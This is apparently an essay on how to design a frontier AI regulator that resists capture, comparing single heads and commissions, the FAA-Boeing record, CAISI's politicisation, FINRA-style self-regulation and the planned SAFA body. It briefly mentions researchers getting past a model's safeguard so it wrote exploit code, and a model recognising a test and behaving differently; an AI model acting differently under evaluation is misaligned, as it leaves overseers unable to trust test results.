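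Under Amodei's proposal, third parties would have to test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed unacceptable danger. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. His model, the FAA, has a single administrator, which fits the case for one head, but Amodei doesn't say whether one person or a commission should lead the regulator.

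The more detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay would let the agency fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court for these penalties, require it to treat equally capable models alike and give developers a fast appeal. They could also forbid the agency to act on its own view of the risk and require a specific violation, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator or a finding of significant catastrophic risk by the developer or an outside evaluator.

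This last safeguard would make it harder for an agency head to punish a company the president dislikes, but it would also stop the head from acting on a danger that both the developer and the evaluator had missed or played down. Developers would then have less reason to capture the head and more reason to capture the evaluator.

OpenAI had published its own plan for federal rules eight days before Anthropic's. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that under OpenAI's plan the government's evaluator could not block a release. If the evaluator missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under such a plan, the evaluator's budget would matter much more than the number of people leading it.

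Khan also warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is constantly open to influence from whoever has the most technical skill. A single head can quickly raise or lower a threshold, so the speed that Sitaraman and Dobkin value needs procedural safeguards. Khan recommends public consultation and a reasoned explanation for every change to a binding rule.

The FAA is an awkward model for a safety regulator because it relied heavily on Boeing when it approved the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

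Congress has long encouraged the FAA to let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. Boeing had about 1,500 employees doing this work, and the FAA office that supervised them had only a few dozen. Late in the development of the 737 MAX, Boeing gave the flight-control software MCAS much more power over the aircraft, and FAA engineers who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software.

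Having one administrator probably had little to do with this first failure, since five commissioners would have received the same incomplete account of MCAS from the same overstretched staff. Delegation was the bigger problem, because Boeing's employees were checking Boeing's work under Boeing's managers. The FAA also had too few engineers to find what the company left out, which made delegation more dangerous. The two problems are hard to separate, since an agency that can't afford enough engineers will want to delegate more.

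The form of leadership may have mattered more after the first crash. FAA staff estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. It had not delegated that decision. Congressional investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected. On a five-member commission, a member who disagreed could have published a dissent, though the commission might also have taken longer to ground the aircraft. When Congress reformed the system in 2020, it kept the single administrator and tightened the rules on delegation, in part by requiring the FAA to approve each employee whom manufacturers choose for delegated work.

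Anthropic's framework avoids the worst feature of the Boeing arrangement by requiring that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer. But the developer would still hire its own evaluator, at least at first, and would have a reason to pick a lenient one. Anthropic acknowledges this risk and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random when the stakes are high. It also says that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. An AI regulator with a strong head and hardly any testers would depend on developers much as the FAA depended on Boeing.

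### Orders from above

The main objection to a single head is that a president or minister has to control only one person. The Global Anticorruption Blog argues that a director may hesitate to challenge the president who appointed her, even if he can't dismiss her. She may also outlast him and treat a successor from the other party too harshly. Since *Slaughter*, this objection is a weaker reason to prefer a commission in the United States than in countries that still protect commissioners from dismissal.

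CAISI, the US centre that tests AI models, shows how easily a government can take control of a small body with one head. In April 2026 the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign just days after he started. Some officials thought this was because of the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the administration carried out a new executive order. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been filling in.

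In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. On 8 November, the Associated Press said in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. The account is more credible because The Information cited a White House official for a similar plan.

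Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials would alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. Its budget is only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

So far this looks more like political control than capture. The officials who wanted the centre to stop publishing pressed for security agencies to have more say, while OpenAI and other companies argued for the centre to keep its power. To show capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a critic would need evidence that developers brought about the change for their own benefit, and these accounts don't provide it. One White House adviser, the venture capitalist David Sacks, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models, but an official can hold that view without acting for a developer.

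Political control can still open a route to capture. If CAISSI's engineers conclude that the pathogen threshold should be 50, a developer that can't change their minds can call the White House office instead. An acting director who could lose the job next week would find it hard to refuse the instruction that follows. And if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders won't learn that its engineers wanted 50 and the White House chose 70.

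In the same month that officials stopped CAISSI's reports, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch, according to the South African news site TechCentral. Amazon researchers had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers simply asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

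Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) says the order was issued on 12 June and required Anthropic to suspend access for foreign users. Anthropic turned both models off worldwide and restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that it said had no rules or protocol.

This was roughly the power that Amodei had just asked Congress to create, but without the safeguards. One official acted overnight, and everyone knew who he was. The decision had the speed and clear responsibility that Sitaraman and Dobkin argue for, but there was no published test that Anthropic could have passed or that outsiders could have checked. Under the stricter options in Anthropic's framework, the government would have had to go to court, and any emergency restriction would have lapsed after a set period unless a judge upheld it.

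The greater risk of capture comes from what developers learn from a case like this. The order itself plainly wasn't capture by Anthropic, which lost two products for a fortnight. Rivals may have gained, but that would be capture only if they had sought the order. TechCentral quotes the R Street Institute's warning that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that the government could use against any inconvenient company. Once a release depends on private negotiation with one official, every developer has a reason to cultivate that official. A developer on good terms with the government might get a lenient deal, or ask for a strict one for a competitor.

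A legislature can reduce this danger without setting up a commission. It could require the head to publish every instruction from a minister or the White House, and to release test results by a fixed date with only security-sensitive details removed. The government could still overrule the head, but voters and rival firms would know when it did.

These protections matter for the draft Great American AI Act, now before American legislators. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, it would make the director of CAISI, as the centre was then called, responsible for licensing and overseeing the private organisations that audit large developers. Developers would also report critical safety incidents to the director. Either duty would give developers a strong reason to care who holds the post, which has had two directors and an acting director in 2026.

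### Australia's planned regulator

Australia still has time to make this choice. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies and propose a new "targeted regulator" to enforce them. The regulator could impose significant penalties, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents rapidly. The government made the announcement on the same day it released a review of how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website.

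The government does not appear to have decided whether a single head or a board will lead the regulator. There is no draft legislation yet, and the summary in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's note, mentions neither. The government has also left open which companies the rules will cover and what independent evaluation will involve. If it chooses a single head, the separate institute could be a useful check, provided it can publish its test results without permission from the regulator or a minister.

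## The case that money, expertise and mandate matter more than the number of heads

The arguments for commissions and for single heads are mostly about who makes the final decision. In *Insulating Agencies* (Texas Law Review, 2010), the law professor Rachel Barkow argues that this focus leaves out much of what makes an agency easy to capture, including where its money comes from, where its officials will work next and what other duties it has. If engineers need a developer's permission to run the pathogen test, it may hardly matter whether one person or five people vote on the threshold.

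Barkow accepts that the older protections can help, since an agency with a single head may be easier to capture and an industry can press a president to influence officials he is free to fire. But officials from the president's party usually want to follow his agenda anyway, and the average appointee leaves after about two years. Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush took about 20 months on average to gain party majorities on commissions, which then tended to follow their priorities.

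Barkow's main example is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which she thinks industry dominated even though it had several members and they were protected from removal. Not everyone accepts this diagnosis, and Nancy Nord, who served on the commission, thought it was too hard on manufacturers. Barkow's evidence is also mostly case histories, which can show how a weakness let an industry capture an agency but not how often that happens.

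She limits her argument to agencies that face pressure from one side only, and says other designs may suit a field where powerful interests oppose each other. This limit fits Bergman and Fredén's tentative explanation of their broadband results. Her argument also covers the pathogen threshold, because most developers want the same thing on that issue.

### Barkow's five factors

Barkow proposes five "equalizing" factors, features that help a dispersed public against an organised industry. The first is the source of an agency's money. A firm that can't persuade an agency can lobby the legislators who fund it. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 1993 to 2001, described constant threats from Congress to cut the agency's budget if it regulated aggressively.

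Some agencies can send their budget requests straight to Congress, which weakens the president's control over them but not Congress's. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had this right and still went decades without a budget increase. Barkow sees more promise in compulsory fees, like those the Federal Reserve charges its member banks. But fees can backfire if firms can choose their regulator. Two federal banking agencies relied on fees from the banks they supervised, and a bank could easily switch between them. Both competed for banks by using their federal powers to override state consumer-protection laws.

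Her second factor is whom the agency may hire and where they may work afterwards. Required qualifications make it harder for a president to appoint people for loyalty alone. For instance, heads of the Food and Drug Administration need scientific expertise, and they have often supported drug regulation regardless of the president's position. Limits on later jobs are meant to stop officials from going easy on a future employer. Experts on the SEC partly blamed officials' hopes of later jobs for the agency's failure to act on widespread trading abuses in mutual funds until New York's attorney general brought a case.

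A Federal Reserve governor who leaves before the end of a term can't work for a member bank for two years. Barkow admits that a ban of this length only weakens the incentive, and that a stricter one would deter good candidates. She suggests paying officials more to make up for the restriction, as the board that oversees American company auditors does.

The third factor is the agency's relationship with other federal agencies. If a department that answers to the president can veto the agency's rules, its other protections do little. Even a duty to consult the department can give an industry early warning of a rule it dislikes. An AI agency that had to clear each new threshold with the Commerce Department would have this problem no matter how many members it had.

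The fourth factor is the role of the states, which can protect the public when a federal agency fails to. Barkow therefore wants federal rules to set a minimum that states may exceed. The same two banking agencies blocked state laws against predatory lending and then largely ignored federal consumer law themselves, which she thinks contributed to the financial crisis. If a federal pathogen threshold of 70 overrode state law, California could not insist on 50. But a small developer might struggle to comply with dozens of different state tests.

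The fifth factor is a set of political tools for overcoming public apathy. An agency may be able to publish information that voters care about, recruit powerful supporters or give a public advocate a place in its structure. CAISSI lost the first when officials stopped it from publishing assessments. Its engineers could still find that a model was dangerous, but they could no longer use publicity to make that finding awkward to ignore.

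### What the word "independent" guarantees

Legislators sometimes try to protect an agency by calling it independent, but American law attaches no fixed set of protections to the word. Datla and Revesz (2013), in *Deconstructing Independent Agencies (and Executive Agencies)*, surveyed the founding statutes of American agencies for seven features:

- removal protection
- fixed terms
- several members
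- party balance
- power to conduct their own lawsuits
- power to send budgets and comments directly to Congress
- power to decide cases

Datla and Revesz found no feature shared by all the agencies commonly called independent. In an earlier survey of 32 such agencies, only 17 had explicit removal protection. Many agencies that lawyers class as ordinary parts of the executive also have some of the seven features they examined, so they place all agencies on a scale from more to less independent.

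Datla and Revesz's scale measures independence from the president, so it can't show which features keep an industry out. But their argument that courts should not read a protection into a statute that doesn't mention it is useful to anyone drafting an AI law. If Congress creates an "independent AI commission" without saying who submits its budget, the White House can claim that power. Drafters would do better to spell out each protection they want in the statute, especially now that *Trump v. Slaughter* has weakened removal protection.

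### When one agency has two jobs

An agency is also easier to capture when it has to both promote an industry and protect the public from it. Barkow cites research on the US Forest Service, which had to both produce timber and conserve forests, but put timber first. Timber was easy to count and the industry asked for more of it, while the benefits of conservation were harder to measure and took longer to appear.

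The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it was responsible for both developing nuclear power and keeping it safe. Congress eventually broke it up, and development went to the Department of Energy and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

After the Deepwater Horizon spill, the Obama administration split the Minerals Management Service into three agencies, each with one clearly defined mission, partly because of concerns about capture (Bagley 2010, *Agency Hygiene*). The inspector general of its parent department had already reported improper contacts between the service's staff and the oil industry. Splitting the agency stops a manager from trading safety for production within one office. It does less to reduce the political pressure that Carrigan found at the old agency.

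Several AI bodies have two jobs of this kind. Ireland's AI Office has to promote AI innovation as well as coordinate enforcement. CAISSI had "innovation" in its name from the start and began inside a department that promotes American business. A minister can easily count the firms such a body has helped or the models they have launched, but nobody can count the pathogens that a strict threshold kept people from making.

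Barkow also cites an argument that agencies with broad jurisdictions resist capture better, because no one interest group dominates their work. An AI safety agency with a single clear mission might deal with only half a dozen large developers. Putting AI testing in an agency that also handles biosecurity or cybersecurity would make developers one group among many, but AI would then compete with other risks for the agency's budget.

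### Fixing an agency after capture

*Agency Hygiene* is a reply to Barkow. Bagley admires her article, but points out that legislators will rarely be able to apply its advice to an agency that an industry has already captured. Voters hardly notice changes to an agency's structure, while the industry that benefits from the existing structure will fight hard to keep it. The break-up of the Minerals Management Service is an exception, but it took a disaster, and the administration could do it without a new law, using powers from a 1950 reorganisation plan.

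It is often hard to tell whether an agency needs a remedy for capture. Bagley gives the example of the federal pipeline safety agency. Over five years, pipeline accidents had killed 60 people and injured 230. The industry may have captured the agency, but the agency may also have lacked money, legal powers or competent staff. A shortage of money might itself have resulted from lobbying in Congress. The same questions would arise if CAISSI, with its small budget, approved a weak pathogen test.

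Bagley doubts that existing watchdogs can answer questions about capture. The Government Accountability Office usually works at the request of congressional committees, whose members may contribute to capture themselves. Inspectors general have excellent access, but each mostly looks for fraud and waste inside one agency. He therefore proposes a new body, probably in the White House budget office, to investigate capture across the government. Its investigators would examine meetings with industry, political donations, job offers and enforcement records, and ask civil servants whether their superiors had overruled them to please a firm.

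The new body would publish reports but have no power to change an agency. Congress could require committees to hold hearings on each report. If that didn't work, Bagley suggests, the body's proposals might take effect unless Congress objected, though he thinks it is too early for such a strong measure. He expects the body to resist capture because it would oversee agencies across so many industries.

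Applied to AI, the weak point of Bagley's proposal is that it puts the investigating body in the White House. He chose that location because the body's reports would attract attention and the president would find them hard to disown. He concedes that a president could block an investigation that threatened his friends, but replies that a hostile president would ignore the findings wherever the body was. However, voters can still read an outside report that the president ignores, whereas he may be able to stop a White House report from being published. CAISI's officials have reportedly been answering to a White House office, so investigators in the White House would share a boss with the people they might need to investigate.

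### What public testers need from developers

Public AI testers need money, models, computing power and staff. A developer can't cut off funding for CAISSI or the UK AI Security Institute, but it can lobby the politicians who set their budgets. CAISSI's small budget also gives it a reason to accept whatever help developers offer.

A larger budget would pay for more engineers and computers, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to hand over a model. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) reports that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A tester who publishes a harsh assessment may therefore get the next model late, or with fewer days to examine it. Testers know they will need to ask again, so the developer doesn't have to threaten anyone.

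Limited computing power can weaken a test without anyone changing the threshold. Suppose the pathogen test has 400 questions and the staff want ten attempts at each, or 4,000 runs. If the developer provides free computing for only 1,200 runs, the staff can make only three attempts at each question. The developer won the same cut from the imaginary commission earlier, but here it happens without a vote or a written dissent.

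Staff are the hardest of the four to find outside the developers. Having worked at a developer can cause staff political trouble even without evidence of favouritism, as it seems to have done for the CAISSI director who came from Anthropic. Barkow worries more about where staff go next. She thinks that in most fields it is reasonable to bar former officials only from jobs that involve dealing with their old agency. But a model tester who moves to a developer will probably work on evaluations that the agency reviews, so even this limited ban would rule out many of the obvious jobs.

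### The Council on Foreign Relations plan

Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST. They and Duffy published their plan through the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in July 2026. At the time, the White House was considering an AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. They accept that such a body could work, but don't think that the composition of its board would be enough to keep it independent. They would separate three functions from the start:

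- **Specifications** define what counts as "safe" and "tested", such as a threshold of 50. Only money from outside the industry would pay for this work.
- **Infrastructure** means the shared software and equipment that evaluators use. Developers would pay for it, perhaps through MLCommons, an AI engineering organisation.
- **Evaluation** means testing particular models. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do this, such as RAND, which has long experience of classified research, together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

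Developers would also sign multi-year agreements that tie their funding to access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. A small group with security clearances would share threat intelligence to help evaluators design better tests, but the government would not write the tests. Evaluators would publish ratings, share confidential findings with the developer and keep dangerous technical details classified.

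Barkow accepts an industry funding its regulator if the fees are compulsory and firms can't escape them, whereas Nguyen and colleagues don't want developers to fund the specifications at all. Their rule is simpler, but it doesn't settle who would pay instead. If Congress pays, the specification writers face the threats that Levitt described. A charitable foundation may lose interest, or own shares in a developer. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law looks safer than either, as long as developers have no say in how the body spends it.

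### Whether the three functions can stay separate

The division between specifications and infrastructure is the easiest to get around. In the earlier example, cutting the number of attempts was enough to bring a model under the threshold. If the specification sets the threshold but leaves the number of attempts to the shared software, the engineers who write that software decide whether the model needs extra safeguards, and developers would be paying those engineers. The specification therefore has to set everything that could change a result, including the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the scoring method.

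Evaluators should also be free to go beyond the shared software when they suspect it misses something. Their results would be harder to compare, and comparable results are the main reason for sharing software. A sensible compromise might be to run the standard test on every model and publish any extra tests separately.

The agreements on money and access protect an evaluator while they last, because a developer can't withdraw one without breaking its promise on the other. But when they end, an evaluator that has annoyed the developer could lose both at once. It would help to stagger the agreements so that at most one developer's came up for renewal in any year, though a law that guaranteed access would help more.

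Evaluators will often be the first to discover that a specification is badly written, for instance because a model can recognise the test and behave differently, so they need to be able to tell the specification writers directly. These exchanges do little harm if both sides publish them, since the two functions are separated to keep out developers' money and instructions.

Keeping the staff of the three functions separate will be much harder. Under the plan, developers would lend engineers to build the shared tools, and the same few hundred specialists may be the best candidates for all three functions. A developer's engineer could build the scoring software one year and help write the specification the next. Nguyen and colleagues call for conflict-of-interest rules and stable careers, so that evaluators don't treat the work as a step towards a job at a developer. Those rules should cover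 moves between the three functions as well as to and from developers. In such a small field, this could leave posts empty for months, so the plan's proposal to fund students who agree to work as evaluators afterwards may matter as much as the rules.

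## The case for an industry-funded body with independent directors

Nguyen and colleagues would keep developers' money away from the people who write AI specifications. In contrast, American stockbrokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces their rules. The government limits brokers' influence by requiring outsiders on FINRA's board and keeping final authority over its decisions. Since the summer of 2026, FINRA has been the main model for a standards body funded by AI developers.

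### How FINRA works

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, which means its industry funds it to write and enforce rules for its own members under a public regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA and has relied on such organisations since 1934. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how this arrangement works and proposes a similar one for AI.

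Brokerage firms must belong to FINRA to trade securities, and more than 3,000 do. Unlike the banks in Barkow's example, they can't escape a strict rule by going elsewhere. FINRA's budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as the SEC's, comes from fees on the industry. The average is roughly $400,000 a firm, so FINRA can displease almost any one of them without putting much of its budget at risk.

The SEC requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. The industry directors know how a rule will work in practice, and the independent directors can outvote them by voting together.

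A minor or uncontroversial change to FINRA's rules takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it. During the next 60 days, the public can comment on the change and the SEC can reverse it. A wholesale revision first needs public comment and the SEC's approval, which often takes a few months.

FINRA also examines, investigates and punishes firms. It can fine a broker, order it to repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own cases, so having friends at FINRA may not protect a broker from punishment.

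### Thomas's argument for an AI version

Thomas thinks competition is the main obstacle to AI safety. A developer that spends longer on testing releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors it needs to pay for the next model. He cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety pledge because it saw competitors "blazing ahead", and OpenAI, which cut the time it spent testing models before release. If every frontier developer had to join one body, they would all have to follow the same rules, so none would fall behind by being careful. A statute could also protect the members from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

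Thomas overstates his case when he writes that competition left Anthropic no choice. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). So a leading developer can sometimes slow down by itself. But six weeks at one company doesn't much weaken Thomas's main point, since the public can't rely on every developer to do the same.

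Thomas also argues that an industry-funded body would know more and act faster than a government agency. Developers keep secret much of what a regulator needs to know, and some of it exists only in their engineers' heads. An industry-funded body could pay those engineers market wages, which an agency can't, and could borrow safety researchers from the developers to help write its rules. It could also update a test without waiting for Congress. Thomas thinks regulators have to act before a model's release, because a court that awards damages after a catastrophe can't undo the harm, and the developer may not have the money to pay them.

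Under his plan, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every developer above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending to join a self-regulatory organisation. The Frontier Model Forum, which most of the leading developers already belong to, would become that organisation. Each member would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. The agency would also have the final say over rules and penalties, which the Constitution probably requires because American courts limit how far Congress can hand public power to private organisations.

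The pathogen test fits easily into Thomas's plan, since his own example is a model that scores above a threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer of such a model would have to run further tests before releasing it. If the results were bad, the developer would have to add safeguards or withhold the model. If it released the model anyway, the organisation could suspend the model and fine the developer. If the organisation did nothing, the agency could go to court, provided Congress gave it that power.

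However, Thomas would let minor changes take effect immediately, as at FINRA, and he counts updates to benchmarks and adjustments to testing protocols as minor. Cutting the number of attempts per question from ten to three would therefore count as minor, but as the example of the five-member commission showed, it can exempt a dangerous model from the rule even if the threshold stays the same. The agency could reverse the change later, but a developer might release its model in the meantime.

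It would be safer to let changes that make a test stricter take effect at once, but require approval before any change that makes it easier to pass. This would create a smaller problem, because incumbents could use the quick route to impose an expensive test on a rival, so the agency would still need the power to suspend stricter rules. Someone would also have to decide whether a change made the test stricter or easier, which may not be obvious when the change is technical.

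The agency also can't use its power of approval to introduce a strict rule if the developers on the board never propose one. It can only stop the organisation from adopting a weak one. In finance the government can modify the rules as well as approve them. An AI agency would need at least this power, and enough engineers to use it. Otherwise Thomas's plan would work much like the FAA's arrangement with Boeing. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the White House would also be able to pressure the agency on a developer's behalf.

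### FINRA's record

Thomas acknowledges that self-regulation in finance has had problems, and cites the "odd-eighths" scandal of 1994 as one example. Dealers on the Nasdaq stock market had avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The dealers' own association, FINRA's predecessor, was supposed to police them. The SEC responded by requiring more diverse governing boards, with some seats reserved for the public.

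The scandal suggests that an industry body without enough outsiders may overlook a practice that enriches many of its members, but also that a public regulator can repair such a body without abolishing it. The dealers accepted the public seats because the SEC had the power to insist on them, so the same repair may not be possible for an AI body that lacks a supervisor.

Thomas's other main example is Bernie Madoff's investment fraud, after which FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers. This is weaker evidence about capture, since Madoff hid his fraud from regulators and the SEC missed it too. Thomas argues that a supervisor could watch an AI body's dozen members much more closely than thousands of brokers, so a developer would find it harder to hide fraud. That seems right about outright deception, but watching a developer is still difficult if the supervisor can't tell whether its tests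 are any good.

Neither case shows whether public directors have made FINRA stricter. Thomas doesn't report how often they outvote the industry's directors, or whether penalties for large firms changed after they gained a majority, which would help answer this. He does say that the SEC has compared self-regulation with other designs and consistently found that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC's view deserves some weight because it knows FINRA better than almost anyone. But it also has a strong reason to be satisfied with FINRA, because if FINRA closed, the SEC would have to take over work that costs nearly as much as everything the SEC does now.

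Thomas would use the founding statute to address other complaints about FINRA. Critics say it is too secretive and has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. People under investigation also lack protections like those of the Fifth Amendment, which lets a person refuse to give evidence against themselves.

### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought the FINRA model to a much wider audience with an essay posted on X on 14 July 2026. He wrote that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, was probably only a few years away, and he called for a US-led standards body. The body would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).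 Hassabis was running Google's AI work at the time, so the body would have governed his own products. He gave up that role in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Hassabis would accept either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation, which leaves open how much of the body would belong to the government. The two could differ greatly in who chooses the directors. If the body followed FINRA closely, most directors would come from outside the industry and a public agency could overturn its rules.

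He was clearer about money. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him saying that funding would need to be substantial and "likely mostly come from industry", because the body would have to hire excellent engineers and pay for large-scale testing. CAISI's small budget gives his argument some weight, since a body with plenty of developers' money could afford all ten attempts at each question.

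But this argument applies mainly to testing. Writing a specification takes skilled people and time but very little computing power, so it costs far less. A body could use the industry's money for computers and testers, and pay for the specification with money from outside the industry, as Nguyen and colleagues want.

If a dangerous model appears, the public may badly need competing developers to stop at the same time, which they can't easily arrange by themselves. The industry body could coordinate a slowdown, but such an agreement would also limit competition, and the members with the best models might favor it to keep their lead. A public agency should probably have to confirm any slowdown within days, publish its reasons, and set an end date.

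### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun planning a body of their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks started before 12 September, when Amodei called on developers to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal.

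On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, often shortened to SAFA (Stan 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Stan adds that the companies had originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

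The fullest account of what happened next is 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays The Information's anonymous sources. They blamed the delay on public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved. If this is accurate, the three companies had asked for a supervisor and the government declined for the time being, so they didn't simply escape supervision.

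SAFA's planned work includes:

- supporting outside testing of models before release;
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spelling out how developers should carry out promises they have already made;
- accrediting independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether SAFA would also test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI had the resources to keep up with frontier models and wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's. Membership was also undecided. The sources did not expect SAFA to assess Meta or many open-source developers at first, though its standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough, as measured by a benchmark SAFA would write.

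The group was also discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, but had not yet approached all of them. Two possible scientific advisers show how hard it is to define independence in this field. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Beth Barnes runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and might one day want SAFA to accredit it as an auditor. Both know a great deal about how tests can go wrong, and a rule that excluded everyone with ties like theirs would leave few candidates who could spot a bad test. Requiring such advisers to recuse themselves from particular decisions might work better.

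SAFA still appears to be only a plan. None of the three companies seems to have announced its launch by early December 2026, and their target extended into 2027.

All three have also made overlapping promises under a voluntary White House accord that six technology companies signed in September. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and would aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. On this timetable, developers may choose their auditors before SAFA has any standards for accrediting them. SAFA would then have a reason to write standards that its founders' existing auditors could meet.

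### How the designs compare

SAFA is reportedly modelled on FINRA, but the table shows that it would face little of the public supervision that FINRA does. In the table, "presumably" marks an inference from the FINRA model or from who is founding SAFA.

| | FINRA | Thomas's AI body | Hassabis's body | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who shapes the board | The SEC, which requires an independent majority | Each developer has a seat; the supervising agency approves the independent directors | Depends on the form chosen | The three founders are discussing candidates for the top posts |
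| Who pays | Member firms | Member developers | Mostly the industry | Presumably its founders and members |
| Who approves rules | The SEC | The supervising agency | Presumably a US agency | SAFA itself |
| Who punishes | FINRA or the SEC | The body, and perhaps the agency | Presumably the body, which could also coordinate a slowdown | No powers announced |
| Who can overrule it | The SEC and federal courts | The supervising agency | Presumably a US agency | No public supervisor |

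SAFA could still do some good. Even if developers captured it, the capture might be weak in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because clear rules for reporting incidents would probably be better than none. An unsupervised industry body can also work alongside a strong regulator, though SAFA would not have one. Thomas notes that the American nuclear industry created such a body after the Three Mile Island accident, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to watch the industry closely.

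Whether SAFA benefits the public therefore depends on what would have happened without it. If its standards fill a gap until Congress acts, the public gains even if the standards are fairly lenient. If legislators decide that SAFA has dealt with the problem, the public may lose a stricter law. When Congress does act, it will probably start from whatever SAFA has written, which would let SAFA set the agenda. The White House has reportedly invited this.

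One of SAFA's planners already wants more than SAFA would provide. In the post announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei renewed his call for compulsory testing and a regulator able to block releases. Advisers to California's governor likewise recommended on 18 November that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

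### Whether independent directors stay independent

Critics of industry-funded bodies worry that independent directors will gradually come to see things as the industry does, even if nobody bribes them. Suppose a retired biologist joins the board of an AI standards body. She works on it a few days a month, and before each meeting she receives 300 pages from a technical committee whose best engineers are on loan from developers. The committee recommends a pathogen threshold of 70. She suspects it should be 50, but she has no staff to check the calculations, and the engineers have always been helpful and honest with her. After a few years she may stop questioning the committee's recommendations.

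Thomas's plan has both features that make capture likely, since he wants developers' staff on the committees that write audit rules and independent directors to balance the industry's. He replies that every form of regulation risks capture, including the present one. Developers already lobby in private, and his organisation would replace this with a formal process in which the government and outsiders have a defined role. He also calls for strong independent representation, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to step in.

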